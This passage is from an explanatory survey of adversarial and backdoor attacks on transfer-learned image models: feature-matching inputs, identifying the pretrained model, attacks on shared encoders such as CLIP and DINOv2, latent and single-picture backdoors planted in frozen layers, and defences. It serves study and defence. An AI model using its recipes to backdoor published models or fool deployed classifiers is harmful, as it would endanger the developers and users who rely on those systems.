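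The attacker doesn't know the 1.2 or the 3, so they can't tell in advance whether 0.1 is close enough. But reducing the feature distance tightens the bound for every possible head, and the attacker can do that using only the public layers.

The bound is also pessimistic. The margin falls by the full 0.3 only if the remaining difference in features points exactly along wₜ − wⱼ. If its direction were random, the typical change with 2,048 features would be about 0.3/√2048, or 0.007. But the remaining difference consists largely of traces of the source image, and a head that separates the source's class from the target's will give weight to those traces. The actual fall should therefore lie between 0.007 and 0.3.

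If the developer also retrained some layers below the head, the attacker has to match the output of the last frozen layer instead. The same argument applies, with ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ replaced by the largest factor by which the retrained layers can magnify a difference.

### How often the attack worked

Wang and colleagues attacked the best downstream model for each of the four tasks from the last section:

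| Task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 (full fine-tuning) | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The source and target images were paired at random, so a success on faces often meant passing a man off as a woman or the reverse. An attacker who can choose a source that already resembles the target should do better.

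The untargeted result for irises is weaker evidence than it looks. It stayed near 100% even when Wang and colleagues matched features at the wrong layer, because the iris network misclassifies pictures after almost any disturbance. The targeted result is more informative, since noise alone would very rarely make the network choose one particular person out of 1,000.

The attack works best at the last frozen layer. On traffic signs, success peaked at the tenth layer, which was the last one frozen. After that layer, the public weights no longer match the downstream model's. Earlier layers are less effective because they respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the image. For faces, matching at the tenth layer or below cut targeted success to 1.2%.

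Wang and colleagues also built models by following the tutorials of three machine-learning services. With only the head retrained, targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time on a flower classifier from Google's tutorial, 99.4% on one from Microsoft's and 88.0% on PyTorch's ants-and-bees classifier. That last classifier has only two classes, so any error counts as a targeted success.

### Identifying the pretrained model

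All this assumes the attacker knows which pretrained model the developer used. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify the pretrained model from the downstream model's outputs if the developer started from one of a known set of public models and retrained only the head.

The method uses the same optimisation with a different goal. For each candidate model, the attacker makes an image whose feature vector is as close as possible to all zeros. If the downstream model really uses those frozen layers, then Wφ(x) vanishes and the scores are just the biases:

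s = W·0 + b = b

With any other frozen layers, the image has ordinary non-zero features and produces ordinary scores. The attacker can tell the cases apart because a head's biases are nearly equal, while its normal outputs strongly favour one class. Wang and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and 1 when a single class has the entire total.

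The training rule from the first section suggests why the biases stay so even. One step on image x changes that image's own score for class j by

−η (pⱼ − yⱼ)(‖φ(x)‖² + 1)

where the 1 comes from the bias and the rest from the weights. If ‖φ(x)‖² is 400, the bias accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the change. The weights do nearly all the learning, and biases that start out equal have little reason to move apart.

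In seven downstream models, each built on a different pretrained model, the biases alone had Gini coefficients below 0.011, while ordinary test images gave values between 0.648 and 0.999. When Wang and colleagues submitted ten specially made images per candidate pretrained model, the correct candidate had an average Gini coefficient of 0.058 or less, and every wrong one had at least 0.443. The method also distinguished two releases of InceptionV3 that share an architecture but have different weights.

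The test fails when the developer has retrained lower layers. The traffic-sign and flower models scored at least 0.839 for every candidate. A failed test is still useful to an attacker because it suggests that the model is a harder target.

### Disturbing the match

Wang and colleagues tested two defences. The simpler one deletes a random share of the pixels before classification, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. On faces, deleting about 40% of the pixels reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.3%, but also reduced accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4%. This defence requires no retraining, so a developer can add it to a model already in use. It does not work well for irises, where deleting 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 51.93%. An attacker can also apply random deletions while computing the altered picture, so that the attack still works after the defence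 deletes pixels.

The stronger defence moves the downstream model's features away from the public ones. The developer trains the head as usual, then unfreezes every layer and continues training on the same data, requiring the new features to differ from the old by more than a set threshold across the training images. Differences are weighted more heavily in features that matter more to the next layer. An attacker who matches the public features then no longer controls the distance that appears in the margin bound.

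| | Accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, before | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, after | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, before | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Irises, after | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

This defence, which Wang and colleagues call injecting neuron distances, also hides which pretrained model was used, because the correct candidate now scores above 0.98 on the Gini test. It made the iris model slightly more accurate, apparently because the extra training found better weights. For faces, training took two hours instead of several minutes. Every downstream model also needs its own copy of all the layers, which loses the storage saved by sharing φ.

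Neither defence does much against untargeted attacks. This weakness matters more for a car's traffic-sign reader, where any wrong answer can be dangerous, than for a lock that opens only for known faces, where the main danger is a successful targeted attack.

Wang and colleagues argue that the distance method has no clear countermeasure, because the attacker lacks the training data and so can't reproduce the retrained layers. That seems too strong. The defence removes a shortcut, but an attacker who may query the model many times can still use ordinary black-box methods, which don't depend on the public layers.

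Retraining a few more layers takes fewer resources, but with little data it can ruin the model, as it did for the face network in the first section.

### Inputs made without a picture of the target

Feature matching needs at least one image of the target. An intruder trying to pass a voice or fingerprint check may not have one, and if they did, they might use it directly instead of computing a misleading input. Rezaei and Liu (2020) dropped this requirement in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. Their method looks for an input that the downstream model will assign with high confidence to some class, no matter which.

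They choose one entry of the feature vector and compute an input that drives this entry to a very high value, 1,000 in their experiments, while holding all the others at zero. If entry i is the large one, the score of class j is

sⱼ = 1000 Wⱼᵢ + bⱼ

The network picks the class with the largest weight on entry i, even if its lead is tiny. For example, if two classes have equal biases and weights of 0.02 and 0.01 on the entry, an entry value of 1,000 makes their scores differ by 10, and the softmax function gives the leading class a probability of 99.995%. In an ordinary face image, the largest entry averages about 24. With the same weights, that value would give a score difference of 0.24 and a probability of 56%.

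The attacker doesn't know which class each entry favours, but can prepare one input per entry and try them in turn. The pretrained face network has 4,096 entries. Rezaei and Liu retrained its head on 5 to 20 new people and measured the share of crafted inputs that the model assigned to someone with more than 99% confidence. The share was 87.82% with 5 people and 79.16% with 20. An intruder would therefore usually get in on the first attempt, so a limit on failed attempts would offer little protection. It took 413 inputs to match each of the 20 people at least once.

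For comparison, a black-box attack that uses only the downstream model's outputs reached 76.12% but needed more than a million queries. The crafted inputs need one query, and an attacker can reuse them against every model with the same frozen layers.

The method sets no limit on visible change, so these inputs aren't adversarial examples in the sense defined earlier. The method can start from a blank image or random noise, and a human guard would not mistake the result for an employee, so the danger is greatest where no person looks at the input.

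#### Defences that check the features

Adding layers to the head does little to stop the attack. With three new layers instead of one, the attack's success rate on five people was still 85.67%. Retraining more of the old layers weakened the attack but also reduced the model's accuracy, and Rezaei and Liu concluded that it was not an effective defence.

In one test, a reject class trained on strangers' faces blocked all the random strangers but let through 78.24% of the crafted inputs. Changing the number of strangers in the training data lowered that share to 41.40% at best, but accuracy on real users also fell to 87.72%.

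Checking the size of the features works much better. The largest entry Rezaei and Liu saw in any normal face was 47.22, so a limit of about 50 catches an entry of 1,000. When they restricted the attack to values of 50, its success fell to 0.0007%. Some genuine images will exceed the limit, but Rezaei and Liu don't report how many.

They also replaced the softmax head with an extreme value machine, a classifier that models where each class's training features lie and rejects anything far from them. It rejected every crafted input. Its accuracy was 95.60%, somewhat below the softmax head's, and it accepted 7.38% of random strangers as one of the enrolled people.

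Neither check is likely to stop the attack of Wang and colleagues, because a picture that matches a real target image has features of normal size, close to those of a genuine member of the class. To defend against both attacks, a developer would need to combine a check on the features with some change to the layers below.

### Using the pretrained model's own head

Most pretrained classifiers come with their original head, which allows a third attack. The attacker ignores the new task, computes an ordinary adversarial example against the original classifier, and hopes that it also fools the downstream model. Published results on this attack seem to contradict each other.

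Wang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a leading white-box method, to compute misleading images from the original network. On all four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of these images fooled the downstream model. The researchers attribute the failure to the new head, whose boundaries between classes differ from the old head's.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) reports far more success. Its downstream model consists of frozen ImageNet layers and a new linear head for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever a pixel has changed by more than a set limit, here 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each step pushes the image towards another ImageNet class, even though the image may not belong to any ImageNet class.

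After 80 steps, the downstream model's error had risen from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so random noise alone would account for about half of the 44-point increase. The computed attack added roughly 22 points, which is still a large effect, and using a different head evidently doesn't prevent it.

#### Why the two results differ

Neither paper explains the difference, and nobody seems to have tested the two methods on the same models. The results most likely differ because the attacks push the features different distances. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools its target classifier, so it can stop just past the old head's boundary. PGD has a fixed budget and keeps lowering its error after crossing that boundary.

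A linear example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the picture's margin under the old head is 1.2 and the distance between the two relevant rows of weights is 3. The shortest move to the boundary has length 1.2/3 = 0.4 and points along the difference between those rows. If the new head has the same margin and the same distance between rows, but the cosine of the angle between the old and new row differences is only 0.1, the move lowers the new margin by 3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.12, to 1.08. A move ten times as long in the same direction would bring the new margin to zero.

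Results from the iris model offer some support for this. Deleting 2% of pixels at random made the model misclassify more than a third of the images it had classified correctly, yet it misclassified fewer than 0.3% of the Carlini–Wagner images. Those images must have been very close to the originals.

The choice of wrong class probably contributes. *Headless Horseman* found that pushing a picture towards a class to which the old classifier already gave a high probability transferred better than pushing it towards an unlikely one. The result for random noise shows that the model under attack was also fragile. An attacker who can get a target image has little reason to rely on any of this, because feature matching moves the picture directly towards that image's features.

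Another experiment in *Headless Horseman* shows that the head matters little when the attacker knows the task. The attacker trained a similar network on the same data, discarded its head, and pushed each picture's features away from the average for its class and towards the averages of other classes. This reduced the accuracy of a separately trained network to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for PGD with the head in place.

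### Full fine-tuning can fail too

Full fine-tuning may be a weaker defence than the flower result in Wang and colleagues' table suggests. In their test on PyTorch's tutorial, targeted attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time after full fine-tuning on ants and bees, compared with 88.0% for a new head. The tutorial trains for only 25 passes at a low learning rate, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the weights had hardly moved.

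The margin bound can include this case. Let φ̂ be the fine-tuned layers, and suppose that fine-tuning has moved the feature vectors of both x′ and xₜ by at most δ. By the triangle inequality,

‖φ̂(x′) − φ̂(xₜ)‖ ≤ ‖φ(x′) − φ(xₜ)‖ + 2δ

In the earlier example, the attacker had reached a distance of 0.1 and needed to stay below 0.4. If δ is 0.1, the distance is at most 0.3 and the attack is still certain to work. If δ is 0.15 or more, the attack may still work but is no longer guaranteed to.

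Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested this more broadly. They used Rezaei and Liu's idea of driving a single feature to a high value, but did so by altering existing pictures, and counted how often correctly classified pictures became misclassified. The network was a ResNet-18, and the attacker had only the public weights.

| New task | Attack success, head only | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, Renofeation | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, Renofeation |
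|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 96.06% | 89.36% | 9.83% | 81.84% | 78.11% |
| Birds | 96.47% | 50.33% | 3.41% | 77.67% | 79.03% |
| Human actions | 92.49% | 73.75% | 7.16% | 77.19% | 79.07% |
| Indoor scenes | 88.95% | 54.75% | 11.08% | 75.37% | 76.79% |
| Flowers | 86.40% | 14.07% | 2.86% | 95.71% | 95.59% |

Full fine-tuning made the attack less successful in every case, but by very different amounts. Chin and colleagues found that, across tasks and training methods, the attack succeeded less often the further the new weights and features had moved from the public ones. The dog pictures fit this pattern well because they are a subset of ImageNet, so the pretrained features already suit them and fine-tuning has little to change.

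The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is plainly visible. But the same attack succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time against networks trained from random weights on the same tasks, so the high success rates come from the other networks' similarity to the public model, not simply from spoiled pictures.

#### Copying the features without the weights

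Renofeation, the defence in the table, starts from random weights and trains the new network to imitate the pretrained model's features on the new task's images. The new network gains much of what the pretrained model has learned, but the two agree closely only on those images and can differ on others, including an attacker's altered images. To keep the new network from copying the features too closely, Chin and colleagues randomly drop some features during training and average the weights from many points near the end.

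Training from random weights without imitation was just as safe but much less accurate, scoring 51.90% on human actions compared with Renofeation's 79.07%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Renofeation lost accuracy mainly on dogs. It needs more training, with 90,000 steps in the main run compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. It also depends on having enough images. With a third of the data, it was 7.7 points less accurate on dogs than the best fine-tuning method. Like the distance method of Wang and colleagues, it protects only against attackers who work from the public model.

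### Attacks on shared image encoders

Recent work has moved from convolutional classifiers to large image encoders such as DINOv2, which supply features to many heads. Pulfer and colleagues showed that one altered picture can disrupt several of these heads at once.

This attack has no target. It moves the picture's features as far as possible from their original values by minimising the cosine similarity between old and new features after subtracting the average feature vector. The margin bound does not guarantee that the attack will succeed, because a head could be insensitive to the direction in which the features moved, but the heads tested were not. On the smallest DINOv2 model, an attack on the features of the individual image patches reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the score for outlining objects from 81.4 to 11.6.

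An attack that Pulfer and colleagues designed for the outlining head was less general. It lowered that head's score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

The same method worked on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, lowering its accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%. The attacker needs no trained head in this case, because CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of written class names. With PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, attacking only the image encoder lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 95.9% to 76.0%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 76.0% should be compared with a baseline of about 50% rather than zero.

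Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, added a second aim specific to transformers. Their attack moves the final features away from the original and also shifts the attention weights, which a transformer uses to relate parts of a picture to one another, towards parts that previously counted for little. With no pixel changed by more than 2 out of 255, it fooled three transformer classifiers in 97.4% to 98.4% of cases. Moving the features alone fooled them in 96.5% to 98.1%, so the attention part adds little for classification. PGD with the correct labels fooled them in 99.8% to 100%.

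Pulfer and colleagues also tested their altered pictures on fine-tuned versions of the encoders, and their results differ sharply from Renofeation's. With DINOv2 frozen, accuracy under attack was 0.2%. With LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, it was 10.4%. After full fine-tuning, it was 92.4% for DINOv2 and 87.3% and 84.5% for two other encoders.

The results probably differ, again, because fine-tuning changed the networks by different amounts. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million pictures, while the datasets in the Renofeation experiments had between 2,000 and 12,000. Pulfer and colleagues' attack also changed the pictures much less than the Renofeation attack did. Full fine-tuning on a large dataset therefore seems to protect well against small alterations, but few developers who freeze their layers for lack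 of data have such a dataset.

An attacker also benefits from knowing which encoder the developer used. Pictures that Pulfer and colleagues computed on one encoder only sometimes fooled another, even one from the same family. Keeping the choice of encoder secret therefore gives the developer some protection, at least until an attacker identifies it.

### Training the frozen layers to resist

All the defences so far leave the public model unchanged, but its publisher could make it harder to attack before releasing it. The standard method is adversarial training, which adds freshly computed adversarial examples to every batch and trains the network to classify them correctly.

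In principle a new head could inherit this resistance. By the earlier bound, if no alteration within the budget can move a picture's features by more than r, none can lower a linear head's margin over class j by more than ‖w − wⱼ‖ r, where w and wⱼ are the head's rows for the correct class and class j. But adversarial training on the old task only keeps the old head's scores stable. Features that the old head barely uses can remain easy to move, and the new head may rely on them.

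Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, found that little of a network's resistance to adversarial examples remained after they replaced its head. They trained a 56-layer network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial examples, then froze it and trained a new head for CIFAR-10.

| Frozen layers | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD from another network | Accuracy under white-box PGD |
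|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.1% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained on single-step adversarial examples | 69.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training helped against examples computed on an unrelated network, but gave no protection against an attacker with the full model. Davchev and colleagues didn't test an attacker who has the frozen layers but not the head. The results for feature matching suggest that such an attacker would be nearly as dangerous as one with full access.

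Training the frozen layers on the stronger PGD examples gave resistance that transferred better but reduced clean accuracy to 64.9%. The best protection came from using PGD examples on both tasks and retraining every layer, which leaves none frozen. This was 5.2 points better against white-box PGD than adversarial training on the new task alone. The experiment is small and old, with 32-by-32-pixel images and one architecture, so it is weak evidence of what adversarial training could do for a modern encoder.

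### Cleaning the picture first

A developer who can't change the encoder can still change its input. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested dithering, which printers have long used to reproduce shades with few inks. Dithering rounds the colour values of each pixel in turn to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels not yet processed. Areas keep roughly their average colour, but the rounding breaks up the fine pattern an attack depends on. A blur then smooths out the resulting speckle.

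One study gave the attacker access to both the smallest DINOv2 model and the classification head added to it. PGD was the weakest of the attacks tested. SIA, the strongest, computes alterations that are meant to survive resizing, rotation and similar processing.

| Treatment of the picture | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
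| JPEG compression | 94.63% | 52.69% | 2.75% |
| Blur | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |
| Strong denoising with a diffusion model | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% |

The combination lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 4 points and the object-outlining score by 7 points. Nearly all the benefit against PGD comes from the blur. The dithering adds about 10 points against SIA. It matches denoising with a diffusion model, a much heavier neural network, and does far less damage to clean pictures.

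Many defences of this kind fail once the attacker takes them into account, so Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker treats the rounding step as if it passed gradients through unchanged. Against this attacker, accuracy under SIA fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%.

Belousov and colleagues describe this as robustness under worst-case conditions, which goes further than the test supports. The informed attack, as they describe it, imitates the rounding but not the blur, which is easy to include because it has an exact gradient. The version that rounds at every step also seems to have worked badly, since even the undefended model kept 91.61% accuracy against it, compared with 0.39% under the plain attack. Its failure against a defended model is therefore weak evidence that the defense works. They limit this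 problem by reporting the worst result over all their settings, but an attacker who models the whole treatment could well do better.

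## Backdoors in the frozen layers that survive a new head

The attacks in the last section change the input image but not the public network. An attacker who can change the network can build a backdoor into the layers that developers will freeze. The backdoor often survives when a developer discards the old head and trains a new one on clean data. One sticker, or one particular photograph, may then trigger it in many downstream models.

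### What clean data can change in the head

Under the training rule from the first section, each step changes W by a multiple of (p − y) φ(x)ᵀ, where p and y list the values pⱼ and yⱼ for all the classes. After training on clean images,

W = W₀ + Σᵢ cᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where W₀ holds the starting weights and cᵢ collects the steps taken on image i, with one number per class. Now suppose that adding the trigger to a picture changes its feature vector by δ. The scores change by

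Wδ = W₀δ + Σᵢ cᵢ (φ(xᵢ)·δ)

If the trigger activates only features that are zero on every clean image, the sum disappears and leaves only W₀δ, the effect of the starting weights, as with the unseen misleading patterns in the second section. In a new head those weights are random and small. With 2,048 features, PyTorch draws them between −0.022 and 0.022 by default, so a single feature that the trigger raises to 20 can shift one class's score relative to another's by at most 0.88. That may change some predictions, but the attacker can't choose the resulting class. A developer can remove this effect by starting a linear head at zero, which does no harm because the error is convex.

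A backdoor is much more dangerous if the trigger produces features that the new head needs. Suppose one entry of φ indicates cats and another indicates dogs. The attacker has altered the frozen layers so that any picture with a certain sticker gives the vector for a dog. Every head that recognises dogs will then classify a cat with the sticker as a dog. The margin bound from the last section also implies that the closer the triggered features are to those of a real dog, the fewer accurate heads can separate them.

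A backdoor in the frozen layers may leave no sign in the training run. If the altered layers give the same feature vectors as unaltered ones on all the developer's images, training from the same starting weights produces the same head and the same validation accuracy.

### A US traffic-sign network retrained for Sweden

In *BadNets* (2019), Gu, Liu and colleagues carried a backdoor from US traffic signs to Swedish ones. They trained a detector on US stop, speed-limit and warning signs, including some with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and random wrong labels. The detector was 86.4% accurate on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the square. They found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that seemed to be active only when the square was present.

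They then acted as an unsuspecting user would, keeping the convolutional layers and training three new fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes.

| Layers under the Swedish head | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoor neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
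| Backdoor neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoor neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in the clean network and 13.3 in the backdoored one, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points of the drop. The backdoor survived but was far weaker than in the US network, as the formula predicts for features that are nearly inactive on clean data. The old head had been trained to use those neurons, whereas the new layers had little more than their starting weights to connect them to any class. On clean data, the backdoored network scored 2.2 points higher than the clean one, so a check of clean accuracy would have ranked it as the better network.

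To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights and biases of the backdoor neurons by a constant. These neurons output zero for any negative input, so the change multiplies their positive outputs by the same constant and leaves zeros at zero. With the largest constant, accuracy on clean Swedish signs fell by more than 15 points. It should have stayed about the same if the neurons output zero on all clean signs, so they must respond to some of them.

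The abstract of *BadNets* gives the average drop in accuracy as 25%. That figure fits the version of the backdoor amplified by a factor of 20, which scored 25.1 points below the clean network on signs with the trigger. For the original backdoor, the gap is 8.6 points. Even the strongest version only causes errors and doesn't let the attacker choose which Swedish sign the network reports.

### Latent backdoors

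Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) solved that problem in *Regula Sub-rosa* with a latent backdoor, which targets a class that the pretrained model doesn't have yet. In their example, an attacker publishes a network that recognises celebrities, hoping that a company will adapt it to recognise its employees, one of whom is the target.

The attacker collects some pictures of the target and some of other people, and temporarily retrains the network on both. During this training they minimise

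ordinary classification error + λ‖φ(x with trigger) − c‖²

where c is the average feature vector of the target's pictures, φ is the output of a layer that developers will probably freeze, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The second term pulls every picture with the trigger towards the target's features. The attacker then puts the original celebrity head back, which removes the target from the list of classes, and publishes the network.

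At this stage the backdoor is dormant. A test that looks for a class that a small pattern can make the network predict will not find the backdoor, because its target is not yet one of the network's classes. The company completes the backdoor when it trains a head that recognises the employee. Inspecting the company's data will not reveal the backdoor, because that data is clean.

The attacker needs control of the pretrained model but no access to the company's data or training. They must guess a class that will appear in the new task, obtain at least one example of it, and know roughly which layers the developer will freeze. The last requirement is easy to meet because publishers normally recommend which layers to freeze.

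Yao and colleagues used a small square in the corner of the picture as the trigger and tested four tasks:

| New task | Layers frozen | Pictures of the target | Attack success | Clean accuracy, backdoored / honest | Success with one picture of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 97.3% / 96.0% | 46.6% |
| US traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 85.6% / 84.7% | 70.1% |
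| 65 faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 91.8% / 97.4% | 92.4% |
| 520 people's irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 90.8% / 90.4% | 78.6% |

Yao and colleagues describe the backdoored models as comparable in accuracy to the clean ones. That is fair for three of the tasks, but the face model's accuracy fell by 5.6 points. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

The attack succeeds more often than the model classifies clean pictures correctly, partly because of the attacker's choice of c. For a linear head, the margin is a linear function of the features plus a constant, so the margin at the target pictures' average feature vector equals the average of their margins. If that average is well above zero, the head assigns c to the target even if it misclassifies some of the target's own pictures. Triggered pictures land near c, away from the difficult cases at the edge of the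 class.

The pattern inside the square also matters. Before changing any weights, the attacker computes colours that move a picture's features towards the target's. On traffic signs, each of 100 random patterns gave a success rate below 20%.

These tests favoured the attacker, because the pictures of the target came from the same collection as the developer's training data. Yao and colleagues also report successful attacks under more realistic conditions, on traffic signs, lab volunteers' irises and politicians' faces.

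#### How deep the retraining must go

Yao and colleagues tried four defences. Only retraining several layers disrupted the attack, and it could reduce clean accuracy. Retraining has to reach the layer where the attacker planted the backdoor. In the face network, a backdoor planted at layer 14 worked every time when the developer retrained the two layers above it. Wang and colleagues retrained the same two layers in their best partial result for faces, so choosing those layers for accuracy would not have removed this backdoor.

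Attackers would like to plant the backdoor in as early a layer as possible, but attacks at earlier layers worked much less well. Yao and colleagues attribute this to those layers' large outputs, which make the features hard to match with limited data and computing power. They expect that an attacker with more of both could target earlier layers.

A latent backdoor also depends on the attacker correctly guessing that the new task will include the target class. If it doesn't, the new head can't predict that class. The trigger would still give different pictures similar features, so the head would probably assign them to whichever of its classes is nearest, but the attacker would have little control over which one.

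### Planting a single picture

A single picture can trigger a backdoor without any visible pattern added to it. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) alter the frozen layers so that one particular picture gets the wrong features. The attacker needs that picture and, to choose which wrong class it is assigned, one reference picture from that class. The attacker doesn't need to know the developer's head, training method or other data.

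With so little data, the attacker can't retrain the network in the ordinary way, because a change in one weight can affect every picture. Ji and colleagues therefore look for weights they can change to move the trigger picture's important features towards those of the reference picture, with little effect on the reference picture's own features. They identify the important features by adding noise to the less important parts of a picture and looking for features that stay large and nearly constant. They then make small changes to the selected weights in one layer and repeat the search.

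In one experiment, researchers altered Google's InceptionV3 and used it to sort pictures of skin lesions into three groups of disease. In 98% of trials, the altered network assigned their chosen diagnosis to the picture they targeted. Accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.3 on skin lesions. Drops this small are easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

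Changing the design of the head weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attack's success rate was 99% with an extra fully connected layer and 80% with an extra convolutional layer. After long fine-tuning of the whole system, it was still about 96%. This fits the finding in the last section that full fine-tuning can leave a network close to its public version. However, 3,239 pictures of skin lesions are too few to show how a large dataset would affect the result.

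The experiment is less informative about new photographs of the same subject. Ji and colleagues tested variations of each trigger picture, and all of them worked in the single-picture attack. But they made these variations by adding noise to the original, and tested them only where the original had already succeeded. A photograph of the same lesion taken on another day, in different light and from another angle, could differ from the original much more. The evidence for the attack is therefore strongest where the attacker can submit the exact file.

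An attacker can also plant several trigger pictures at once. With ten, the network gave all of them the attacker's chosen diagnoses in 90% of trials, and its accuracy on other skin lesions fell by 1.2 points.

### Shared encoders and how they spread

*BadEncoder* (2021) extended backdoors to image encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled images or pairs of images and captions. A single altered encoder passed its backdoor to classifiers for several tasks at once. The attack had a high success rate and preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and existing defences were insufficient to stop it. The tests included OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with text, and an encoder from Google.

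Such an encoder has no head to discard, so the backdoor has to be in the features from the start. To force a particular class in each of several tasks, the trigger must produce features that each task's head assigns to its target class. The attacker therefore needs some idea of what those classes look like, just as in a latent backdoor.

A backdoor spreads further when more developers reuse the network. Ji and colleagues examined 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 and found that 13.7% used at least one of five popular families of pretrained image networks.

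Someone other than the original publisher could also plant a backdoor by swapping the model file. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained networks, to see whether users could detect a swapped file. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Of 27 model pages, 20 listed no hash. One widely used model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The Keras library listed hashes, but a bug prevented its download function from checking them.

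These are old findings about particular services, and Gu and colleagues reported the bug to Keras. Even a correct hash only confirms that the file is the one its publisher released, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was in the network before the publisher computed the hash.

### Retraining the head as a cure

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested whether retraining the head removes a backdoor. They planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 by poisoning its CIFAR-10 training data, then retrained parts of the network on a small set of clean images.

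They used four attacks. BadNet stamps a checkerboard patch in a corner, and Blended mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. SSBA adds an almost invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The label-consistent attack leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct. The following averages cover all four attacks, with 0.5% or 1% of the training images poisoned:

| What they retrained | Starting head | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
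|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 89.94% | 94.68% |
| Head only | Old | 90.91% | 94.35% |
| Every layer | Old | 74.36% | 92.61% |
| Every layer | Random | 52.60% | 93.64% |
| Every layer except the head | Random, then fixed | 15.11% | 91.81% |

Retraining the head alone did nothing to remove the backdoors. The most effective of these methods, which Min and colleagues call FE-tuning, instead replaces the head's weights with random ones, keeps them fixed, and trains the layers below to fit them. The old features don't match the new head, so training has to change them substantially. FE-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

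The label-consistent attack was one large exception to the average for FE-tuning, still succeeding 64.97% of the time with 1% of the images poisoned. FE-tuning also did much worse on German traffic signs, where a wider set of attacks succeeded 43.87% of the time on average.

#### What this test leaves out

The head-only result doesn't cover the usual case, where a new head is trained for a new task. The network kept its ten CIFAR-10 classes, including the attacker's target class. Retraining also appears to have started from the backdoored head, since Min and colleagues describe random starting weights only for other methods.

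The old head matters because its weights already connect the trigger's features to the attacker's class, through the term W₀δ. Retraining on clean images can't remove the part of that connection that is perpendicular to all the images' feature vectors. A random head has no such connection, so the 90.91% could overstate how well these backdoors would survive a new head.

But the row for retraining every layer from a random head suggests that the backdoors would not disappear. The attacks still succeeded more than half the time there, even though the old head was gone and the layers below were free to change. The new head must have learned from clean images alone to associate the trigger's features with the attacker's class, which can happen if clean images of that class have similar features.

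### Why fewer poisoned images can leave a more durable backdoor

When Min and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the training images, retraining only the head cut the attack success rate to below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by no more than 2.5 points. Against the label-consistent attack, retraining the head also worked when they poisoned only 5% of the images.

They attribute the difference to how separable the features are. With 10% poisoning, pictures with the trigger formed their own cluster in feature space, away from clean pictures of the attacker's class, so a head can stop assigning them to that class without losing accuracy on clean pictures. With 1%, the two groups were mixed, so a head that classifies the clean pictures correctly will tend to put the triggered ones in the same class.

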